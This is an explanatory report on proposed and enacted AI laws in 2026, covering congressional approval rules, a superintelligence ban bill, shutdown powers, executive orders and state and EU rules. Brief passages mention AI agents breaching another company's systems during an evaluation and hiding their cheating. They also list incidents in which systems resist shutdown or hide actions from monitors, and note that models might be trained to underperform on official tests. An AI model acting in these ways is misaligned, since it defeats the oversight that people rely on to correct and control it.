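The bill calls for a later law to require approval of AI products but would not require it itself. It doesn't name the body that would give approval, set a compute threshold or specify what happens if that body never answers. A future Congress could give the decision to an agency, as the 2023 framework did, or keep part of it for itself. Until such a law passed, companies could release models without approval, but they would have a strong reason to support one because they could not build new data centres without it.

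The list would put pressure on a future Congress but could not bind it. One Congress cannot prevent the next from changing an ordinary law, so a later one-sentence Act could repeal the moratorium without creating any review of AI products. The President would have to sign that Act, or Congress would have to override a veto. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, described a prohibition that lasts until Congress "passes" comprehensive legislation, but the Senate text requires the laws to be "enacted". The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted a version that also requires express termination but omits the conditions, including product approval.

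The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The Secretary would presumably decide which laws were comparable. Few if any countries would qualify at first, so the ban would apply to allies as well as rivals. The ban would not end with the moratorium on construction, so a later Congress would have to lift it separately to allow unrestricted exports.

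The Associated Press thought the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

### The same vote under three rules

Suppose all seats in Congress are filled and every member votes. The President supports an action, such as a large chip sale, but 55 senators and a majority of the House oppose it.

Under a disapproval rule, the action goes ahead. With a fast track, the 55 senators and the House majority can pass a resolution, but the President vetoes it, and an override needs 67 senators, 12 more than the opponents have. Without a fast track, they fail earlier because they lack the 60 votes needed to end debate. Under S. 4456, which provides only for notice, they would have to pass an ordinary bill and would again fall short of 60 votes.

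Under an approval rule, an action is blocked unless Congress votes for it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, would set such a rule for chip exports. With a few exceptions, such as humanitarian exports, nobody could send an advanced AI chip to China unless the Secretary of Commerce approved the export and Congress then enacted a joint resolution approving it. If only 45 senators voted for the resolution, it would not reach the President, and the export could not go ahead.

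The action also fails under a ban that only a new Act can lift, such as the data-centre moratorium, because the action's supporters cannot pass that Act.

The approval rule and the ban have the same result here, but their results can differ when the majority changes sides. If 55 senators and most of the House supported the action, they could pass a fast-track approval resolution, but they could not lift a ban if the other 45 senators filibustered.

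| Rule | 55 senators and a House majority oppose | 55 senators and a House majority support | Opponents needed to stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Approval, with a fast track | Stopped | Goes ahead | 51 senators or 218 representatives |
| Approval, without a fast track | Stopped | Stopped if 41 senators filibuster | 41 senators or 218 representatives |
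| Ban until a new Act | Stopped | Stopped if 41 senators filibuster | 41 senators or 218 representatives |

Krishnamoorthi's bill has no fast track, so it belongs in the third row, where the numbers match those for a ban. But Congress would have to approve each export separately under his bill, whereas one Act could lift a ban for good. The bill would expire after three years, and exports would then need only any permission other laws required.

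The Democrats will be close to this position from January 2027. Even if all of them opposed a chip sale, blocking it over a veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. The 42–2 committee vote shows that many Republicans support oversight of chip sales, but voting for a review process is easier than voting against their own President on a particular sale.

Khawam prefers a review process to a fixed ban, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it. The satellite controls that Tiahrt cites are an example. Congress moved commercial satellites onto the stricter arms-export list in the defence act for fiscal year 1999, and did not restore the President's power to relax those controls until the act for 2013.

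### What a vote on a training run or model release would need

Chip exports already go through a licensing system that Congress can oversee, and each sale has a buyer, a quantity and a delivery date. A law giving Congress a vote on AI models would first have to require developers to apply for permission and wait for an answer. The wait matters most for an open release, because nobody can recall a model once it is released. A vote after training has begun could still be useful if the run lasts several months and the law lets the government halt it.

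The law would also have to define when a developer needs a new vote. A chip stays much the same after delivery, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after Congress has approved it. Congress could not keep up if every update needed a vote, but without any further votes a developer could get approval for a modest system and then add dangerous capabilities.

The most important evidence might be classified. For example, tests could show that a model helps people attack power stations, and publishing the details would help attackers. Mast's June amendment deals with a similar problem by limiting the licensing information in a resolution to the type and number of chips and the final user. A resolution on a model could likewise name only the developer, the system and the permitted use.

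Members of Congress would still need to see the evidence before voting. For arms sales, committee staff can request classified briefings, and most other members rely on the committees' conclusions. A law on models could use the same method, but the committees would need technical staff and the right to question the developer and the testers, so that Congress would not have to rely on the executive's summary of its own case.

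Thirty days may be too short for Congress to do that work. Khawam considers it too short for evaluating a complex arms sale, and evidence about a new model could be harder to judge. A longer period would cost developers more. Epoch AI's projection implies that an approval rule would also require Congress to vote roughly once a week. A disapproval rule would require votes only on disputed models, but the President could nearly always win them.

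Some releases might also be urgent, such as the release of a model that can find security flaws before criminals do. The arms-sales law lets the President skip congressional review in an emergency, and the Trump administration did so in 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia. The chip bills have no such exception, which Khawam finds defensible because nobody is likely to need an emergency sale of AI chips to China or Russia. An emergency release of a model is more plausible, but a broad exception would let the President avoid the vote whenever Congress seemed likely to refuse.

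Sanders turned to a ban on AI systems themselves in his later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. A ban does not require a vote or classified briefing for each model.

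## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, immediately pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Only Congress could lift the ban. The pause would end once the department was ready, and the department would then decide which companies could build and release advanced systems.

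Sanders had announced the bill three weeks earlier in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that AI companies admit they don't fully understand their technology and are losing control of it. The sponsors cited the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the use of AI to create new viruses. They also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if it became unsafe. Under those promises, each company would decide for itself when development had become unsafe, whereas the bill would have the government decide. A company could also withdraw its promise, and Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had done so.

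### Who could end each part

| Part | What the law would forbid | Who could change the outcome | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Congress, by a new Act | The ban continues |
| Pause | Developing systems that use 10²⁵ or more operations in training | The department, by completing its staffing and rules | The pause continues |
| Permissions | Building or selling advanced AI without a charter, or deploying it without approval | The department | The company has no permission |

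*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which links to the bill and its section-by-section summary, reported that the pause would end when the new agency is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The sponsors' own summaries also say the agency would set the rules. The introductory line of MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) described a pause "until Congress establishes federal safety rules", but the body of the article gave that role to the agency. Ending the pause would therefore not require another vote by Congress. By contrast, the U.S. Senate text of Sanders's data-centre moratorium would keep it in force until Congress enacts new legislation.

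Congress could still affect how long the pause lasted. Either house could prolong it by refusing to fund the new department, unless the Act itself provided enough money. The Senate could also reject the President's nominees. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress could cancel the department's rules, unless the bill exempts them. Cancelling the rules might bring the pause back, since ending it depends on having rules in place, but the President could veto the cancellation.

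The President would have more influence than Congress over the timing. A President who disliked AI could leave senior posts empty, while one who wanted companies to resume work could appoint a Secretary to write a short, lenient set of rules. The sponsors say the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop the rules, but the bill's scientific board would only advise.

The department might never be literally "fully staffed", as the condition requires, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. In their press releases, the sponsors use the looser phrase "up and running" and do not say who would certify that the department has reached that point. If the department certified its own readiness, companies might sue it for taking too long, and supporters of the pause might sue it for certifying too soon.

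### What the pause would cover

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in S. 2938 and in Romney's bill, and is low enough to cover a model like GPT-4. Romney's bill would have required owners to report data centres with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, and a data centre of that size could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at full capacity. A company would therefore have to stop almost all work on new frontier models, and on many models well behind the frontier.

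Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Most specialised medical tools probably use far less computation than the threshold. Medical researchers who rely on the newest general-purpose models would have to work with existing ones until the pause ended.

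*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. However, companies keep retraining their chatbots after release. If retraining a large model counts as development, the pause would keep existing products in their current form and might stop companies from correcting dangerous behaviour. A workable law would have to allow safety fixes without letting companies use them to add new capabilities.

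The sponsors describe a pause in development and then a requirement to get approval for deployment. It is similarly unclear whether companies could release models during the pause that they had already trained. If they could, they would have a reason to do so before the department began to review them.

The sponsors don't say in their press releases who could change the threshold. Unless the Act gives the department that power, only Congress could change it, by passing a new law. If the department had the power, it could free some systems from the pause early by changing the threshold.

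### How the department would grant or refuse permission

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports. The department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Because companies would need approval to release each model as well as a charter to operate, the bill is closer to the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft than to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, under which one licence might have covered several models.

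A company might not need approval for each training plan. Roll Call says the company would have to submit the plan, but mentions approval only for deployment. The company could not build the model without a charter, though, so a department that disliked a plan could probably stop it by threatening to withdraw the charter.

The department's rules would determine what an applicant had to show. In their release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, the sponsors describe the rules' purpose as "safe and secure development and deployment of AI". Officials could read that as requiring proof of safety or only a set of tests, so one Secretary could impose something close to a ban and the next could approve applications routinely, without another vote in Congress.

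The department would keep its powers after approving a model. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. These powers resemble the recall that Stuart Russell proposed to senators in 2023. Neither would reach copies of an open model on other people's computers.

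A company could normally challenge a refusal in federal court, unless the Act limited that right. Judges would mostly examine whether the department had followed the law and given adequate reasons, and would leave the technical question of safety to the department. Congress would not vote on charters or models.

### Prison, dissolution and forfeiture

The bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, Tom's Guide reports. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting without a company, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking the law. In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. Prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive meant to build superintelligence, but an honest mistake would not normally be enough for a conviction.

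Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains that this means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system that had already been built.

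The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Romney's bill and the Center for AI Policy's draft also had long prison terms, so the larger change is the penalty for companies, which is dissolution. Under S. 2938, a leading company could pay the minimum fine out of a few days' revenue and continue operating.

A penalty this severe may be hard to use. Hospitals, banks and government departments might depend on the company's products, and a government would hesitate to close the company over a disputed test result. Withdrawing permission to develop new models would be a more credible threat, because customers could keep using existing ones.

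Enforcement would also depend on the administration, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". In November, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) described a new unit meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud. Prosecutors under such a President might never bring a case. A company would still take a risk by relying on that, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, and a new administration could bring them in that time.

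### How the definition changed in September

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence more broadly than in the release that accompanied the bill:

| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with people | Matches or exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
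| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Danger | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

Both versions define a system as superintelligent if it meets either the performance test or the danger test. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 instead requires high performance together with autonomy and self-modification. A highly capable system that could not act on its own might therefore meet Sanders and Casar's definition but not the one in S. 2938.

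The change in wording could determine whether a model is banned. Suppose a regulator divides mental work into 100 domains, and a model beats people in 40, equals them in 30 and does worse in 30. The September 3 definition would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people in 70 domains, which is surely a broad range. The performance test in the release would not ban it, because it exceeds people in only 40.

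The September 3 wording might have banned artificial general intelligence as well. The later wording is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. It also no longer covers systems that can "undermine" the US government, a word that could have applied to a program merely good at producing propaganda.

The release does not mention systems that someone could easily modify to become superintelligent. If the Act does not cover them, a company could do nearly all the work and leave the last step to a customer. If it does, prosecutors would have to show what counts as an easy modification, and the answer changes as developers find cheaper ways to improve a finished model.

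Stan describes the bill's test as performance above the human level in "most domains or tasks". Counting tasks could give a different result from counting domains. Medicine is one domain but contains thousands of tasks, such as reading a scan or comforting a patient, and a model might outperform people at most of them but still do worse at the ones that matter most to a doctor.

In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar also described superintelligence in terms of control, as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This is closer to the sponsors' stated reason for the bill, but whether people can control a system is a different property from how capable it is. A mediocre program might be impossible to turn off if it had copied itself to thousands of computers, and a system that surpassed every scientist might remain under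 control in a secure laboratory.

### Whether a court or regulator could apply the performance test

To use the performance test, someone must decide which people to compare the system with. A model might write better legal documents than the average adult but worse ones than an experienced lawyer. The test could also use the best expert in each field, or a team. Choosing the average adult would make the ban apply years earlier than choosing the best expert, if AI keeps improving.

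Someone must also decide which domains to count. A finding of superintelligence would be more likely if the list included many kinds of programming and mathematics, and less likely if it included more physical or social skills. The result also depends on the testing conditions, because a model may fail a task on its first attempt but succeed when it can search the internet and try 100 times.

A court would face these questions in a criminal trial, where American law requires a statute to give people fair warning of what it forbids. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) to strike down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause was too vague because it required judges to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and estimate its risk. But the Court did not object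 to laws that apply a broad standard to what a defendant actually did.

That distinction would help the government, because a jury would consider a particular system and evidence of what it can do. If the model beat leading experts in nearly every field, a defendant could hardly claim that the law was unclear. That defence would be much stronger for a model that beat average adults but not professionals, because reasonable readers could disagree about whether the Act covered it.

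The department could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a list of domains, the human scores to beat and the conditions for each test. Companies would then know the limit, though they could train a model to stay just below it or to do badly on the official tests. The department would also be deciding much of what the ban covers, even though only Congress could formally change the law. For example, comparing models with the best experts would permit many systems that a comparison with average adults would prohibit.

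Testing also comes too late for a ban on development, because a company may have already committed the offence by the time the results show superhuman performance. The recklessness standard makes this fairer, since a company that continued after seeing its scores rise towards the limit would know the risk it was taking. In practice, the department would have to prevent superintelligence through the permission system, by refusing plans for models that might exceed the limit.

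### The danger test and the warning signs

The danger test covers systems that the performance test could miss. A model that is superhuman only at biology and hacking would not outperform humans in most domains, but it might still be able to cause a catastrophe. However, no one can safely test whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. Experts would have to infer this from narrower abilities, such as finding software flaws or persuading people, and from how well society could defend itself. The same model could therefore meet the test one year but not the next because governments had repaired their computer networks.

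Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Naming these characteristics partly addresses a common criticism that campaigners against superintelligence do not identify the abilities they want to prohibit. A regulator can test for each characteristic much more easily than for superintelligence.

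But a ban on any degree of these abilities could cover existing models. Amodei told senators in 2023 that AI tools could supply some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents in the July breach had tried to hide their cheating. Ordinary software that rewrites its own settings arguably modifies its functions. The law would need to specify how much help, deception or modification it prohibits.

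Other accounts of the bill suggest less severe consequences. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. According to the sponsors' release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company might keep a model if it could correct the problem. If so, officials would decide which warning signs required a correction and which required the company to stop.

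Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar places special importance on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A rule against it would be easy to evade if one employee's signature counted as human input, so the department would have to look at how much of the work people actually directed.

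Trump made the terminology more confusing on 29 September, when he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the new term for now covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The sponsors' bill has its own definition, so the order would not widen the ban to all AI. But opponents could suggest that it does, and the sponsors would need to keep their definition separate from any that Congress adopted at the President's request.

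### The case over China and the cost of waiting

Casar said some people in the technology industry told the sponsors that the United States should not impose a pause on its own companies without an international agreement. Trump has made a similar argument, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that the United States is far ahead of China. By pausing alone, the United States could lose that lead and its influence over how anyone develops the technology.

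The sponsors reply that the bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban. The AI department would work with the State Department on agreements, and the government would use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi during Xi's visit to Washington that week.

This reply is incomplete because the American pause would begin at once, while an international agreement might take years or never come. Export controls could slow foreign developers that need American chips, but they would have less effect on developers that already have chips or can make them at home. The bill could have made the pause depend on other countries joining, but then one unwilling government could have blocked it.

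The disagreement depends mainly on whether people could control a superintelligent system. If they could, the country that built one first might gain an enormous advantage, and Trump's argument would have force. If they could not, the first country to build one would be harmed along with everyone else. Even then, a ban in one country would only delay superintelligence unless other countries adopted one too, though the delay could be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems.

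Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the bill, saying he wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, which would not necessarily require a ban.

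Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". Casar answered supporters of voluntary commitments by saying that no other industry relies on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason for binding rules, but S. 2938 and a licensing law would also bind companies. To justify a ban, its supporters would have to argue further that no permit conditions could make superintelligence safe enough.

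Several employees of AI companies signed a statement of support. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quoted two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

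Scholz's view supports a ban for as long as that danger lasts, and he recommended one "for the foreseeable future". Uribe's uncertainty could also justify a long pause while researchers try to find out which outcome is more likely. Under the bill, anyone who came to believe superintelligence was safe would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban, because the department could not make exceptions.

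### What the November elections changed

The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it that autumn. The Associated Press had given it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree even on much weaker AI rules. Like S. 2938, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The sponsors said in September that it should be a top priority if the Democrats retook both houses, so they have a clear reason to reintroduce it.

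The Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, so from January they will chair the committees and decide which bills get a hearing or a vote. Engadget also expected the new majorities to investigate what AI companies had done over the previous two years. Such investigations could produce evidence for a ban, and Congress can conduct them without the President's signature.

By Lau and colleagues' seat count, the bill could pass the House without any Republican votes even if as many as 41 Democrats voted against it. Passing the Senate would be harder, because even a united Democratic party would need some Republican votes to end a filibuster. The sponsors come from the party's progressive wing, and other Democrats have their own ideas about AI policy. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and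 Casar introduced their bill.

Trump would almost certainly veto a ban on something he has promised to encourage, and the Democrats could not override him without many more Republican votes. Abolishing the filibuster would not change that, so the Democrats' argument over Senate rules matters little to this bill until another President takes office, in January 2029 at the earliest.

If a future Senate abolished the filibuster to pass the ban, it would also remove the ban's main protection against repeal. A later Congress could then repeal the ban with a simple majority and a President willing to sign.

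## What governments have adopted so far

None of the American approval proposals has become law. By December 2026, the federal government relied on voluntary testing and company promises, while California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that rely on disclosure and audits. The European Union could restrict a model after its release. China required approval for AI services offered to the public, but not for training. The table also includes two plans from the US House of Representatives that compete with the approval proposals but have not passed.

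| Measure | What it covers | What officials can block | Who decides on release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Nothing | The developer | Release is lawful |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Frontier models of the signatories | Nothing | The developer | Release is lawful |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Nothing | The developer, after publishing a report | Release is lawful |
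| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Systems whose computation would cost over $100 million | Continued operation after an incident | The developer | The system keeps running |
| State laws | Frontier models; California's threshold is 10²⁶ | Nothing | The developer, after making disclosures | Release is lawful |
| EU AI Act (in force) | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ | Continued access to the market | The developer | The model stays on the market |
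| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Public generative AI services able to influence opinion | Public launch | The internet regulator | The service cannot launch |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

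Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose and which would use it to protect critical infrastructure. The public release would presumably come later, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the 30 days as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer could offer access for a single day. It also doesn't require the developer to wait for the results, or to change its plans if officials find the model dangerous.

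The same section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't use the order as a legal basis for licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later President could revoke the order without Congress's approval.

The government was already testing some models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary agreements between major developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce. The testing began under President Biden and covers biological and chemical risks as well as cybersecurity. The new order's definition of a covered model depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

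Bargaining centered on the length of the review. Aletihad (2026) reported that the original draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that companies had pushed for 14. Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. He later signed a nearly identical order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sam Altman, who in 2023 had asked senators to create an agency that could license models, said the order "gets the balance right".

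### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page in which the companies promise four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into other systems
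- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems

The accord gives the government a smaller role than the June order, because it provides for auditors that each company can choose, rather than government testers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories promise to fix the problems that auditors find, but they do not promise to hold back a model until then.

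The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President Vance presented it as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The text leaves room for legislation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress codified only these steps, companies would be legally required to use auditors but would still decide for themselves what to release. The next official plan may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that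 Trump announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the deadline in early February 2027.

### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act

In the same week as the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It would place its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

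These large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment. The framework would have to explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to explain how the company decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

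The draft's licences are for independent auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue them, and each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor to examine its safety practices twice a year. The auditor would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

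If the auditor found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections and tell the Center. The developer would then have to describe the actions it had taken, "if any". The Center could refer the case to the Attorney General, but neither the Center nor the auditor could block a release. Another clause forbids any government from regulating companies with the information they share with the Center. A court would have to reconcile that clause with the Center's power to refer cases.

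A company's own framework could still restrict which models it releases, because developers must comply with their frameworks and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce this. If a company had promised not to release any model that failed a certain test, the government could try to hold it to that promise. But the company could rewrite the framework first, and it would have 30 days after a significant change to publish the new version and its reasons.

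The section on frameworks and reports would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Because companies would have a year to publish their frameworks, that duty might apply for only two years. Starting in 2028, the Center would have to report to Congress each year on any gaps in its powers. It could use that report to ask for an approval requirement, though Congress would not have to respond.

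*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Some summaries date it to June, when the draft appeared. The bill keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and includes the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to suspend a model. Lau and colleagues wrote in early December that Trahan was revising the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

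### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their largest systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers a system only if its development used computation worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model used only inside the company would therefore not be covered.

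The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower, because the Secretary may give an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds of incident:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
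- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A system could meet the third or fourth condition without hurting anyone, so the Secretary could sometimes act before a disaster. But the incident must happen outside "structured testing". That exception might have covered the summer's best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI, which disclosed the breach in July, could have argued that it was part of a test. The government could have replied that testing ends when an agent attacks someone else's computers.

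A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary failed to answer within five days, the request would count as refused, whereas under Romney's bill a developer could release its model if the official did not respond. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order would cost up to $20 million a day, 20 times the minimum fine in S. 2938.

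The bill sets no expiration date for shutdown orders. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on each order, but Congress would not vote on whether to continue it. Shutdown orders would also have little effect on openly published models.

According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, supporters of the bill include the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January if it has not passed by then.

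### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires outside audits. None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Even the ban would not have required government approval, because developers would have judged the risk themselves.

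The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without an Act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a December 2025 order that set up a task force to sue states and threatened their broadband funding, a White House plan for national legislation, and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the President has no authority to cancel state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

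Pre-emption by Congress is more likely to survive in court, because valid federal statutes override conflicting state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At a panel debate on pre-emption, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", while Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that conflicting state rules place heavy costs on small companies in particular (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

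The wording of the federal clause would decide whether a state could create its own approval requirement. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state licensing law might fall outside these areas, though developers would surely argue that licence conditions on testing and disclosure fall within them. On 19 November Trahan proposed to let any state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one, which would give a state licensing law a much better chance of surviving.

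### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can then ask for documents and evaluate the model.

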